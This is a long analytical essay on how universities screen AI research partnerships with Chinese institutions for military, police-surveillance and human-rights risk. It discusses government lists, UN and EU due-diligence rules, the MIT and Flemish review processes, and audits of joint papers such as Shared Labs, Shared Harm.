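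Chinese-language pages often reveal more than English ones. An officer who reads Chinese, or pays someone who does, can search for a laboratory's name together with *guofang* ("national defence"). She can also check job advertisements, patents held jointly with weapons makers, and the funders named in papers. A grant for "equipment pre-research" usually means military funding. She should save dated copies of web pages, since universities can take them down.

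The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in November 2019. Its researchers used open sources, many of them in Chinese, to profile universities, military academies, defence companies and police colleges. They recorded defence laboratories, credentials for secret work, and links to espionage or export control lists, and graded each institution's risk as low, medium, high or very high. The grades are ASPI's own judgement and have no legal force. The Dutch risk indicators, *Indicatoren voor Risico-inschatting Internationale Samenwerkingen Kennisveiligheid*, recommend the tracker and the Canadian list.

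The evidence behind the original profiles is at least seven years old, so a university may have opened a defence laboratory since ASPI's researchers looked. The tracker also covered only 32.2 percent of the British collaborations that CEIAS examined, and CEIAS suspects that its own count of risky partners is therefore far too low. That may be right, but ASPI set out to profile institutions with military or security work. Some partners may be missing because they do no such work, and an officer can't tell from the tracker alone which ones those are.

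### Why police links are harder to find

Military research often shows in a university's structure, such as a defence laboratory or a parent ministry, but work for the police usually doesn't. A city police bureau buys cameras and software by tender, and the award notice names the winning company but not the professor who wrote the algorithm.

The officer checks the business register for firms in which the university holds shares or a professor is a director. She then searches procurement notices for *gong'an* ("public security") together with the names of those firms and their subsidiaries, as Human Rights Watch did when it traced the supplier of the Xinjiang police platform. Chinese databases sometimes block foreign users, and police forces don't publish every contract, so an empty search is only weak evidence that a firm doesn't supply the police.

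A shared director is only a lead, because a professor may sit on the board of a company that sells to the police but have had no part in developing the product it sells them, or the company's director may be a different person with the same name. The officer needs to find a connection to the proposed research, such as a patent the professor and the company both hold, or a joint laboratory that would receive the results.

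A government list can also include a surveillance company for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Commerce put CloudWalk, a face-recognition company, on the Entity List in 2020 over abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The reasons for its 1260H listing in the Federal Register are indirect ownership by the state assets commission and official support as a "Little Giant", a label for promising specialist firms. An officer who read only that entry would not learn about the abuses.

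Morrison Foerster notes that the US Commerce Department's definition of a Chinese "military end user" includes the national police, so exports to a police institute may need a licence even if the institute has no connection with the army. Commerce's published list of military end users is incomplete, and exporters have to identify the rest themselves.

### Checking the person and deciding

When a project involves a visitor or a named co-author, the officer compares the person's CV with their publications in English and Chinese. She looks for gaps, military employers, outside funding and second posts, including concealed ones. She should identify people by their co-authors and the Chinese characters in their names, because thousands of people can share a romanized name like Wei Zhang. She should ask every applicant for the same information, whatever their nationality.

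A degree from one of the Seven Sons is a reason to ask what a researcher's doctoral project was and who paid for it, but it doesn't show whom she works for now. The access she would have in the new laboratory matters as much as the answers.

The officer considers the legal findings first. If the project is lawful and she finds nothing troubling, it proceeds. If she finds a risk she can contain, the university may add conditions, such as limiting the work to results that both sides will publish, refusing the partner's equipment, or reserving the right to leave if the partner is added to a restricted-party list. The university should refuse the project if the research is likely to benefit the military or surveillance user that raised the concern, because conditions on laboratory access would not prevent that.

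Screening works best before anyone has made a commitment. Ohio State's *Federal government restrictions on Chinese military companies* (2026) encourages researchers to request a risk review before they engage with a foreign institution or company. After the July update to the Section 1286 list, the University of Illinois urged "extreme caution" about starting or continuing collaborations, including informal ones. A university therefore has to screen the partners in its existing projects again when a list changes.

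### A worked case: USTC

Suppose a speech-recognition group at a British university wants to work with the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). The officer screening the partnership finds that the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs USTC, and that both are on the Section 1286 list. The Pentagon lists some of the academy's quantum centres separately. The officer would not expect to find USTC on the 1260H list, because that list covers companies.

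Taylor gives Commerce's reasons for putting USTC on the Entity List, which have little to do with speech. Commerce accused 22 institutions, including USTC, of advancing China's quantum technology and of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items for that purpose. It also accused USTC of advancing China's nuclear programme. Kevin Wolf, who ran American export controls under President Obama, thought the quantum listings were notable because they were based solely on the institutions' participation in China's quantum industry.

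The more relevant finding is in the listing of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that USTC students founded in 1999. The university and the company later set up a national speech laboratory together. Commerce listed iFlytek and other companies in 2019 over Xinjiang. USTC's own listing, five years later, does not mention this.

The British group should decide based on the topic and iFlytek's role in the work. It could reasonably collaborate on a paper about why neural networks generalise, provided both sides published everything and the group sent USTC no controlled items. It should not work with iFlytek's laboratory on identifying speakers in recorded phone calls, because the police could use the results directly and the group could not stop them. Searching the government lists for USTC alone would not have distinguished between the two projects.

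### The university or the department?

The Pentagon is inconsistent about how much of a university it lists. It lists all of Fudan but only one part of Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy, which studies foreign policy. The list therefore bars a Pentagon-funded mathematician from working with a mathematician at Fudan but not with computer scientists at Tsinghua, even though MERICS found that Tsinghua does important military AI research.

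Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* that every institution on the list had shown "problematic behavior" and that in many cases officials had documented the diversion of American research funding. He may be right, but Frontado notes that the department did not detail its evidence against individual institutions, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem at Fudan was one laboratory or the university's management. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of politicising research and raising discriminatory barriers, according to *美国防部将部分中国科研机构列入制裁清单，中方回应* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In its reply, the ministry did not address the conduct of any particular university.

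There are good practical reasons to judge the whole institution. The university usually signs the contract, its leaders can move staff and equipment between departments, and a visitor who learns something in a civilian laboratory can take it to a military one at the same university. Laboratories also change their names more easily than universities do. But a large university employs thousands of researchers, most of whom have nothing to do with weapons or policing, and a single grade for the whole university doesn't let an officer tell them apart from those who do. The Dutch indicators allow a narrower check because they define a partner as an organisation or part of one, down to a single research group or laboratory.

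Where the law leaves a choice, it is better to judge the department than the whole university, provided the officer can find out who shares the department's staff, money and computers. If she can't, the university's overall record is her best evidence. American universities may soon lose that choice. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 of them to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, and that some responded by cutting research links.

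## Must universities check for harm to human rights?

Universities usually don't have to. If a compliance officer discovers that a Chinese partner sells cameras to the police in Urumqi, no general law in Britain, the United States or the EU requires her university to assess how that affects the people who live there. EU export law contains one relevant duty, but it concerns covert surveillance tools and covers very little academic AI research. Otherwise, universities can use a UN standard for companies, which isn't law, and some have written their own procedures.

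### The UN standard

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a company should respect human rights wherever it works, even if local law demands less. Its due diligence should start before it signs a contract. It should identify the particular people a project might harm and consult them, or ask independent experts such as human rights defenders if it can't reach them. It should judge severity by how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether it could be put right. It should repeat the assessment when the project or the political situation changes. It also has to consider risks to other people, whereas British security guidance mostly covers only risks to the organisation itself.

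The company's next step should depend on its connection to the harm. If a university followed the same standard, it would be causing harm when its own researchers recorded people's voices without consent, and it should then stop and help to put things right. It would be contributing to harm if it tuned a face-recognition model for a company that it knew would use the model to pick out Uyghurs for the police. In that case it should end its own part and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the company's behaviour, to reduce any remaining harm.

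A university could also be directly linked to a harm without contributing to it, for example if the company took software from a joint project on crowd safety and sold it to the police on its own initiative. The UN sets no fixed response in such cases. The university should use any leverage it has and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing how severe the abuse is, how much it needs the relationship and whether leaving would hurt anyone.

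The harm must be linked to the university's own operations, products or services. For example, proving a theorem about graph colouring with a partner university would not link a university to a surveillance contract that another of the partner's departments holds.

### Does it apply to universities?

*Engagement versus endorsement*, an OpenGlobalRights essay on Western campuses in China, argues that the UN's definition of a business enterprise is broad enough to include universities. Genoud and Pils (2023), in *Universities' responsibilities to respect and protect human rights transnationally*, argue that universities may be businesses, since British ones sell and export education. They add that if universities are not businesses, the UN's principles on business and human rights are even more relevant to them. Eva Brems, a human rights lawyer who helped design Ghent University's screening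 policy, agrees with this second argument in *Universities as human rights actors* (2026), because universities perform a public function.

One objection to applying a code for companies is that a public university may be part of the state, so the state's own treaty obligations fit it better. Those obligations sound stricter but may do less to protect people abroad. A state must protect people from abuse by others within its territory or jurisdiction, but international law does not generally require it to regulate what its companies do abroad. For example, a woman whom the police follow through Kashgar is outside Belgium's jurisdiction. Ghent's policy nevertheless suggests that a public university might have a duty, within its powers, to protect people as well as to respect their rights.

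Academic freedom is a more serious objection. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences counts choosing academic partners as part of it, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Protesting and Teaching about Israel-Palestine in the Netherlands*. A car maker has no comparable claim to choose its suppliers. But ethics committees already limit academic freedom. They can stop a psychologist in Delft from running a harmful experiment on volunteers, so it would be odd if academic freedom fully protected a project that harmed people in Kashgar.

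The ethical argument for including universities is persuasive, but it has little legal effect because the UN principles create no new legal obligations, even for the companies they address.

### What is binding

The clearest binding duty is in Article 5 of the European Union (2021) dual-use regulation. It covers "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the EU's control list, and these can include software and technology as well as equipment. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the duty can arise in two ways. The national licensing authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. Alternatively, if an exporter learns through its own due diligence that someone intends to use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, it must inform the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The European Union names researchers among the people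 who can be involved in such exports.

The definition excludes most AI research. An item counts only if it is "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through data from information or telecommunication systems. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), the item must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. An ordinary camera in a public square falls outside the definition. Face-recognition software that analyses stored video might fall inside it, but officials would have to examine what its developers designed it to do. A general vision model would almost certainly fall outside, even if the police could quickly adapt it for covert surveillance.

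"Aware" is also a demanding test, because the exporter must have positive knowledge of the intended misuse. Knowing that misuse is possible isn't enough. But the exporter can't avoid the duty by staying ignorant, because the Council expects it to investigate. One of the Council's warning signs is a user with an obvious relationship to a government that has a record of repression. Read literally, that describes every state university in China. This warning sign is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish what a particular laboratory will do.

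It is less clear whether Article 5 covers basic research. The European Commission's (2020) control list exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain from controls on technology. But Article 5 concerns items that aren't on the list, so the exemptions may not apply. A researcher who knows that a police institute wants her unpublished tracking tool shouldn't rely on calling the work "basic". If she has already published the code, there is little left to control. The Commission has also recommended compliance procedures for research organisations, but these aren't binding.

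Some countries have due diligence laws for companies. Privacy International, a campaign group in London, cites France's 2017 law on multinationals and Germany's 2021 law on supply chains. The EU adopted a directive in 2024. Legislators did not design these laws for academic collaboration, but they could affect a university indirectly, for example if a German car maker that sponsors a robotics laboratory asks about the laboratory's Chinese partners.

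Criminal law is even less likely to apply in the ordinary case. Under the usual international standard, a person aids and abets a crime by knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on it. Pils (2021), in *Complicity in democratic engagement with autocratic systems*, examined English and German law using an invented case of a Chinese dissident at a London university. She concluded that it would be hard to hold the university liable for the harm he suffered, and that the law is right to set narrow limits.

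Outside export controls and sanctions, universities that check for harm to people in China mostly do so by choice. British and American funders do not require such checks, and Dutch guidance only advises universities to ask about human rights.

### How some universities check

MIT introduced a special review in 2019. Its *Elevated-risk project review process* covers formal projects with partners or funders in China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, and work that MIT staff or students do in those countries. Professional staff first investigate the partner and suggest changes to the project. If significant risks remain, they refer the project to three senior officials, who either approve it with a plan for managing the risk or stop it. A faculty committee also advises on a small number of projects.

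MIT's reviewers consider whether anyone could use the results to infringe rights in the partner's country, and whether the project could lend legitimacy to violations there. *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024) also includes a question about whether people properly agreed to provide biometric and genetic data. The review also covers American security, American competitiveness and the risks of turning the project down. MIT doesn't publish how much weight each consideration gets, so outsiders can't tell how it balances a risk to Uyghurs against a benefit to its own laboratories.

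*University Engagement with China* (Lester, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) proposed firmer limits for MIT. Under the proposal, MIT would refuse any research that might contribute to a government's abuses against its own people. It would also refuse any relationship with a company if credible evidence showed that the company was contributing to the suppression of human rights in Xinjiang or elsewhere in China. The paper reported that the review had rejected some projects, approved many and changed others, but gave no numbers.

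Ghent University instead decided to screen all its international partners, under a policy that took effect in 2017. It chose this because many of its academics wanted to boycott Israeli institutions in 2015, but an advisory body did not want to single out one country. VLIR, the council of the five Flemish universities, built on Ghent's policy in its non-binding *Recommendations for implementing a human rights assessments at the Flemish universities* (2019).

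Under the Flemish model, the researcher first checks both the partner and the planned activities. If she finds a problem or has doubts, specialists at the university investigate further and discuss the consequences with her. They may recommend changing the project, excluding the partner, or continuing with monitoring. Any human rights violation in the planned activities counts, but violations in the partner's record count only if they are serious or systematic, such as imprisoning minorities in "re-education camps". The human rights record of the partner's country doesn't count against the partner. VUB, a university in Brussels, rates the result green, amber or red, and requires ethical approval for amber.

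Brems and Vandenhole (2026), in *Human rights screening*, report that the Flemish universities reached different decisions about EU-funded projects with Israeli partners. Ghent decided to end its work with them in 13 projects, while KU Leuven decided to continue its work with Israeli universities. Except at Ghent, the universities' human rights commissions have so far handled only Israeli cases, so their record doesn't show how they would judge a Chinese AI laboratory.

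The war in Gaza also led many Dutch universities to set up committees. *Human Rights Screening of University Partners* (Brems and Vandenhole, 2026) lists nine that have adopted a human rights policy or a screening mechanism, and three that intend to set up a committee. Delft's version is a "permanent moral deliberation chamber". *University Council, protect academic freedom*, an article in Maastricht University's newspaper, Observant, objects that flexible criteria give such committees too much freedom. It cites a committee in Tilburg that advised cutting all Israeli ties, and argues that the standard should be direct involvement in violations. That would make decisions more predictable, but it could clear a company that supplies the police but takes no part in arrests.

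MIT's review and the systematic part of the Flemish review apply only to formal agreements, so two professors can write a face-recognition paper together without going through either if they sign no contract.

Other codes deal mainly with foreign interference and academic freedom. Australia's voluntary guidelines on foreign interference in universities, first issued by a joint taskforce of government and universities in November 2019, concentrate on risks to Australia and its universities. Pils cites Human Rights Watch and Thorsten Benner, director of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, when discussing calls for codes of conduct and for pledges against anti-democratic funders' influence. The code that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2019 mainly protects academic freedom from pressure by the Chinese government. It would help a student whom Chinese officials threatened over her thesis,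 but not an AI group deciding whether to share a model.

### Checking one AI project

Suppose a language-technology group in Antwerp wants to build a speech-recognition model for Uyghur with a university in Xi'an. The group hopes the model will produce subtitles and help Uyghur speakers use software in their own language. The Chinese university would supply thousands of hours of recorded phone calls. It also runs a joint laboratory with a company that sells software to police forces.

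The first question in the University of Antwerp's *Indicator diagram* is whether a partner is involved in serious or systematic human rights violations. The group should therefore investigate the joint laboratory first, to find out what the company sells, which police forces it sells to, and whether the company would receive the model.

The people at risk are the speakers in the recordings, who may not have agreed to their use, and anyone whose calls the police could search with the finished model. The group can't safely ask people in Xinjiang what they think, because a call from a foreign researcher could get them into trouble. It could instead ask Uyghur organisations abroad and researchers who study policing in the region.

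The harm could be very severe. The model would process the speech of millions of people, and someone the police detained because of a phone call could never get back the time she lost. The likelihood of misuse is harder to judge. A police contract for the same kind of software would make misuse quite likely, while a contract for office software would be much weaker evidence. The group will rarely have enough evidence to estimate the likelihood numerically, so it should give more weight to severity.

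How much the project adds to surveillance depends on the company's existing technology. Another academic model may make little difference if the company already sells a good Uyghur speech recogniser. But if the company has struggled because recordings are scarce, and the Antwerp group specialises in training models on small amounts of data, the group might supply the method the company lacks. The group's work could add much less if it were on Mandarin, for which data and commercial systems are plentiful.

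The group has the most leverage before it signs, when it can refuse the phone calls, exclude the company and insist on a right to leave. Once it has handed over a working model, it can complain or end the partnership, but it can't make the police delete their copy. I expect a careful committee would reject the project as proposed. It might accept a project on reading old printed Uyghur books, which would be much less useful to the police and could still be useful to Uyghur readers.

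### The complicity argument

Critics of such collaborations often argue that they make a university complicit in repression. The argument has four premises:

1. The partner serves repression.
2. The joint research helps it to do so.
3. The university could know this.
4. Withdrawing would reduce the harm, or at least the university's part in it.

If all four are true, the university has a strong reason to withdraw.

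Whether a partner serves repression depends on how broadly one defines the connection. Every public university in China would fail a loose test, so it would not help anyone choose between them. The Flemish test is better because it requires that the partner itself commit serious or systematic violations or actively contribute to a government's. It covers a laboratory that builds a system for tracking Uyghurs, but not a university that merely receives state money. Universities can also violate rights on their own campuses. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Hong Kong universities have penalised students for peaceful protests and used security guards to monitor them. This is a reason to worry about the students on a joint project even if its subject, such as protein folding, has no obvious link to repression.

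It is often harder to show that the research helps. Defenders of collaboration reply that the results will be public, so the company that supplies the police can read them whether or not a Belgian professor is a co-author. This is a good reply for a general result that she would have published anyway, but a weaker one if the paper would not exist without the partnership, or if the partner also gets months of advice, trained students and code that works on its own data. Lester and colleagues defend open research as the foundation of American universities, but still want MIT to refuse projects that might contribute to abuses.

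Brems and Vandenhole report that when Ghent stops a project, the reason is almost always the partner's human-rights record rather than what the research might do. The Flemish guidelines treat a partner with serious violations as a problem even when the project has nothing to do with those violations, which goes further than the UN's idea of a direct link. Since the research may not contribute to the violations, this policy needs another justification. One possible justification is that working with a respected university makes an abusive partner look respectable. That is a fair objection to a signing ceremony with a police minister, but a weak one to a mathematics paper that only a few specialists will read.

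Social Science Space's *Major UN Report Documents China's Serious Human Rights Violations in Xinjiang* (2022) presented the UN human rights office's findings directly to British universities. Since then, no university could reasonably plead ignorance of the general situation. A university could still know about Xinjiang without knowing that a particular laboratory in Hangzhou supplies its police. It is responsible for what a competent search would have found, including in Chinese-language sources. If the laboratory's police contract was secret, the university has an excuse until someone reveals it.

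The effect of withdrawing is the most uncertain part of the argument. Another university may take over, or the partner may carry on alone, so the people under surveillance may notice no difference. The Chinese researchers who lose a foreign colleague may have had no part in the abuse. Pils draws on work by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who accept that contributing to someone else's wrong is sometimes the best choice in a bad situation. The Flemish guidelines also allow a project to continue under monitoring if it is likely to do more good than harm to human rights.

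Still, a university can have a reason to stop its own contribution even if someone else will replace it. Most people would think it wrong to write software for finding dissidents, even if another programmer would otherwise do it. The university's reason is stronger the more direct its contribution is. Pils also describes "structural" complicity, in which people merely take part in processes that produce unjust outcomes. She treats this as a reason to accept political responsibility and monitor the effects, but doesn't think it always deserves blame. A university could meet that responsibility without leaving every partnership.

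The remaining objection is that a university applies a double standard, and seems politically motivated, if it examines Chinese partners but ignores abuses by Israeli, Saudi or American ones. MIT is open to this criticism because it names three countries, although it can review risky projects elsewhere. The Flemish rules are written even-handedly and cover Belgian partners too, but most of the commissions have considered only Israeli cases. Belga News Agency's *Flemish universities stop cooperation with Israeli partners accused of human rights violations* reports that this followed an open letter from thousands of students and staff, which suggests that protest influences which cases committees examine. Inconsistency is a good reason to examine the neglected cases, but it doesn't make a project with a surveillance company in Xinjiang any safer.

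The argument is therefore strongest against a fairly small group of projects, in which the partner has a documented role in repression and the research would improve the tools that partner uses. It gives little reason to end joint work on theory with a large Chinese university whose only known fault is a contract in another department.

### Should governments make the check compulsory?

Campaigners want governments to require universities to carry out human-rights due diligence, partly because of audits such as *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, which examined Western universities' joint papers with surveillance-linked Chinese AI laboratories. Campaigners have some support from the UN principles, under which states should require due diligence, where appropriate, from businesses that they own, control or substantially support. The case for requiring it is stronger the more a business relies on taxpayers,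 and many universities rely on them heavily.

Making the checks compulsory would also reduce the differences between universities. At present, a project that Ghent would refuse might go ahead in Leuven, and a university that checks carefully may lose work to one that doesn't. Genoud and Pils want a more concrete version of the UN principles for higher education, but they think rules alone won't be enough while universities depend so much on commercial income.

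A duty to investigate every partner would be expensive, and much of the effort would go to projects with little potential for harm. Universities would also have to find police contracts that even specialists can miss. If governments drew up the list of abusive partners instead, they might leave out their allies. The Dutch screening bill ran into trouble partly because officials couldn't define where screening was necessary, and a broad human-rights duty could have the same problem.

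A narrower duty would be easier to defend. It could apply only to publicly funded projects that develop ways to identify, track or monitor people. The university would have to record who the work could harm, what it found out about the partner and why it went ahead. Funders could introduce this without a new law. UKRI, for example, already requires due diligence on partners and could add this duty to its grant terms.

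## What have audits of past AI collaborations found?

Investigators have found thousands of joint papers between Western universities and Chinese institutions that work with the police or the army, as well as institutions that hide those ties. They have rarely found out what happened to the research afterwards. In AI, they nearly always infer the link between a joint paper and a surveillance system in use.

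### Shared Labs, Shared Harm

In December 2025 Strategy Risks, a firm that sells intelligence on political and corporate risks in China, published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for it. Both organizations benefit from alarming findings, so their inferences need checking.

The researchers searched tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional documents from 2020 to 2025, according to The Spectator Australia's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). They focused on two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that the two labs published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025,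 about 3,000 of them with co-authors abroad.

The evidence about the laboratories themselves is fairly strong. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) says that Lu Jun, SAIRI's director since 2020, is a senior scientist from CETC, the company behind the Xinjiang police platform. SAIRI also works with a Ministry of Public Security institute that handles technical surveillance and digital forensics, and in 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime. Zhejiang Lab has received at least $1.25 billion from its provincial government and has six army institutes as partners. A compliance officer who knew this would have good reason to closely examine a joint project on tracking people.

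Funding is harder to interpret, because an acknowledgement shows that an author had a grant but not that any of the money went to China. SAIRI's papers acknowledged the US National Science Foundation (NSF) 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. The Spectator Australia gives 106 acknowledgements of NSF across all the papers in the study, equal to less than 4 percent of the number of papers with overseas co-authors. Strategy Risks accepts that the Chinese laboratories rarely receive the grants, but complains that this lets the laboratories avoid due diligence. The complaint is fair, because a funder that checks only the partners named in an application won't notice a co-author who joins later.

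HRF's main British example is CAMERA 2.0, a University of Bath programme with about $13 million from UKRI. It formally listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. HRF says the project focused on gait recognition, or identifying people by how they walk. But CAMERA stands for Centre for the Analysis of Motion, Entertainment Research and Applications, and its researchers are best known for capturing movement for films, games, sport and rehabilitation. Software that measures a patient's limp doesn't identify the patient, although its measurements could help someone do so. The listing is evidence that Bath had a formal relationship it needed to screen, but not that Zhejiang Lab received any of the money or used the results.

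Strategy Risks also concludes that problematic collaborations are "systemic features" of Chinese AI research. It can't establish this from two laboratories it picked because of their links to the state. A random sample of laboratories might support the same conclusion, but nobody in this debate has taken one.

The universities' side is mostly missing. NTD, which carried reporting by The Epoch Times, says the organisations named did not respond to questions before publication. According to Fox News, the report describes the main problem as the "shocking normalization" of such partners, not covert espionage.

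### Two of the papers

Strategy Risks named AlphaTracker as one of SAIRI's projects with American universities. According to the HRF press release, the system combines "pose estimation, multi-object tracking, and identity recognition" and can monitor individuals continuously in crowded settings, but the individuals tracked in the original paper are mice.

*AlphaTracker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a free tool for neuroscientists studying how laboratory animals behave together. The software finds each mouse in a video frame and marks its snout, ears and tail base. It then draws boxes around the animal and its body parts, measures how much they overlap with the boxes in the next frame, and gives the best match the same number. "Identity" here means that each mouse keeps its number from frame to frame. The software cannot determine who a person is, and this kind of matching would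 lose track of someone who walked out of one camera's view and into another's.

Chen and colleagues adapted the tool from AlphaPose, a program for tracking human bodies that some of the same Shanghai researchers had already built. The American co-authors helped make it work on mice. Strategy Risks worries that it could be adapted back to track people, and Chen and colleagues do mention humans among the subjects it might follow after more training. But a police contractor would do better to start with AlphaPose, which already works on people.

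QDTrack is a better example for the audit. This program follows objects through a video by learning what each one looks like, so it can find the same pedestrian again after a bus has passed. *QDTrack* (Fischer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists safety monitoring and self-driving cars as common uses of such methods, and reports tests on standard collections of street video. A company that sells smart cameras or one that makes delivery robots could plausibly use it, and both could download the research without a Chinese co-author.

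Both papers list the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among their authors' employers, not SAIRI, which is a different organisation with a similar name. Strategy Risks may have treated the two as one, or it may know of a tie to SAIRI that the papers leave out. If it treated them as one, its figures for SAIRI are too high, and its findings about Lu Jun and the police institute have no bearing on these two papers. The Shanghai laboratory is also state-backed, so a university would still need to screen it, but under its own name.

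### What a count of papers can show

QDTrack also illustrates a weakness of all such counts, which is that one author's change of job can create a link between institutions. *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (Pang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version, listed no Shanghai employer. Jiangmiao Pang, the lead author, was then at Zhejiang University. By 2022 he was at the Shanghai laboratory, so the journal version counts as a collaboration between that laboratory and ETH Zürich, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

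A larger American audit, *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), looked for American co-authors on papers by laboratories that China designates as national defence laboratories. The study, from the non-profit Center for Research Security & Integrity, found nearly 1,800 such papers published between January 2019 and July 2025, involving 45 laboratories. Of these papers, 313 credited US federal funding. The study also acknowledges that co-authorship statistics are snapshots that give little information about the nature of a partnership, and that a paper may reflect work done several years earlier.

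The study's great strength is its choice of designated defence laboratories, because there is no dispute that they do defence work. That choice also makes the study less useful for assessing AI collaboration. About a third of the papers came from work with three laboratories that specialise in materials for military aerospace, and AI is only one of several fields covered by the rest.

The funding total is less convincing. Stoff and colleagues link at least $943.5 million of federal money to the collaborations, and they think the true figure is higher. That is about $3 million for each paper that credits a federal grant, far more than a typical paper costs. They presumably counted the full value of each grant, including spending unrelated to China.

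The totals also depend heavily on who counts as a military partner. In an earlier count, Stoff included every Chinese institution that belongs to the military or supports defence research, and found about 27,000 joint papers over almost the same period, fifteen times as many. Strider, a private intelligence firm, has reported 100,000 instances of collaboration with entities connected to the Chinese army. All three figures could be correct. ASPI's *Major Expansion* counts at least 68 universities that are officially part of the defence system or supervised by China's defence industry agency, and a total that covers all of them will include many researchers in general fields such as chemistry.

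These counts are still useful for identifying partners and funders, and they can show whether collaboration continued after a government warning. Stoff and colleagues make a reasonable case that it did, and that a simple web search would have exposed many of the 45 laboratories. But a count can't distinguish a year of shared laboratory work from a few emails about a figure, or show which side learned more.

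### Hidden affiliations

However, a web search would not have exposed all of them. Stoff and colleagues report that most of the 45 laboratories leave the word "defence" out of their official English names. The Russell Group (2024) also lists organisations that obscure their military links among the threats its members face.

UK-China Transparency's *One Network, Two Systems* (2026), by Eugenio Benincasa, provides evidence that some individuals' records change as well. It identifies 34 British university partnerships with China in cybersecurity, computer science and telecommunications that are registered with the Chinese government, almost as many as in all 27 EU countries together. Thirteen involve universities inside China's defence research system, and four of the Chinese institutions hold top-secret clearance for military research.

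Benincasa then read the staff profiles of more than 100 academics at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) and nearly 80 at Beihang University. He found repeated references to military funding, redacted project titles, and connections to intelligence agencies, including the Ministry of State Security. During his research, information about defence work disappeared from some profiles. UK-China Transparency thinks this raises questions about deception, though the cause may be a new secrecy rule or routine website maintenance. In either case, a compliance officer who checked those profiles later would not find the deleted information.

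BUPT's main British partner is Queen Mary University of London. Their joint institute has produced more than 9,600 graduates with degrees from both universities, and 465 joint computer-science papers. The papers are more relevant to research security than the teaching, which mostly covers material that students could learn anywhere, especially because many of the BUPT staff involved also do defence research. Checking whether the two kinds of work overlap would require comparing the joint papers with the defence projects one by one, and the redacted titles make that difficult.

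Defence Matters' favourable review, *One Network, Two Systems*, notes that Benincasa does not want Britain to stop working with China. He proposes a Canadian-style list of high-risk institutions, and funding to help universities leave risky partnerships.

The most serious allegation of concealment came on 30 September 2026, when MI5 published an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 says the institute's main purpose is to fund academic research that "directly improves MSS [Ministry of State Security] technical capability for espionage". *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on the institute's projects, which included AI, cybersecurity and ways to hide messages inside ordinary files. MI5 accepts that many did so in good faith and that some may not have known who was paying. China rejected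 the allegation as a fabrication.

MI5 has not published the evidence behind its claim, so outsiders can't check it. But an intelligence service has access to information that no bibliometric study can capture, and it would be embarrassing for MI5 to be wrong about a named institute. Under the National Security Act 2023, it is an offence to do something that one knows, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service. After the alert, a professor who keeps taking the institute's money will find it hard to claim they didn't know.

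Investigators occasionally obtain direct evidence of what a partner wanted. Read's *UK University Collaboration with China Sparks National Security Concerns* summarises emails that *The Guardian* obtained about the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, a state-owned firm that helps develop Chinese military drones. The emails indicate that the firm tried to use its relationship with a prominent British university to get advanced AI, possibly for military purposes. Such emails are better evidence of intent than any number of joint papers, though an attempt to get technology doesn't prove that the firm succeeded.

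### Congress and the universities

The US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has published several reports on joint American-Chinese research since 2024. The committee's Republican majority staff wrote the first, *CCP on the Quad* (2024). According to Stoff and colleagues, the committee later found that over half of the joint papers it surveyed that credited the Defense or Energy Department involved partners in China's defence research and industrial base.

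Universities have disputed what the committee inferred. Georgia Tech, which ended its partnership with Tianjin University in Shenzhen as the 2024 report appeared, said that no research had taken place at the joint institute and that no federal money had gone to China. Berkeley, which was giving up its stake in a joint institute with Tsinghua, said its staff did only research that they published openly. Openness is a good answer to an accusation of leaking secrets, but it doesn't address the committee's broader worry that China's army benefits from open research too. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who organised a letter from more than 700 academics against a ban, responded to that worry in *Science*. He said that his work on quantum matter depended on Chinese expertise, and that any military use was so distant that secrecy would be "ludicrous".

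In its 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research, the House Select Committee on the CCP identified several projects involving organisations with documented roles in human rights abuses or mass surveillance. It also described two cases of possible military benefit. One was joint work on hypersonics with one of the Seven Sons of National Defence. The other was basic research on nitrogen with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, which "allegedly" led to breakthroughs in powerful explosives. In the nitrogen case, the committee describes a route from a paper to a weapon, but only as an allegation. The surveillance cases are weaker because the committee showed who took part but not that anyone used the results.

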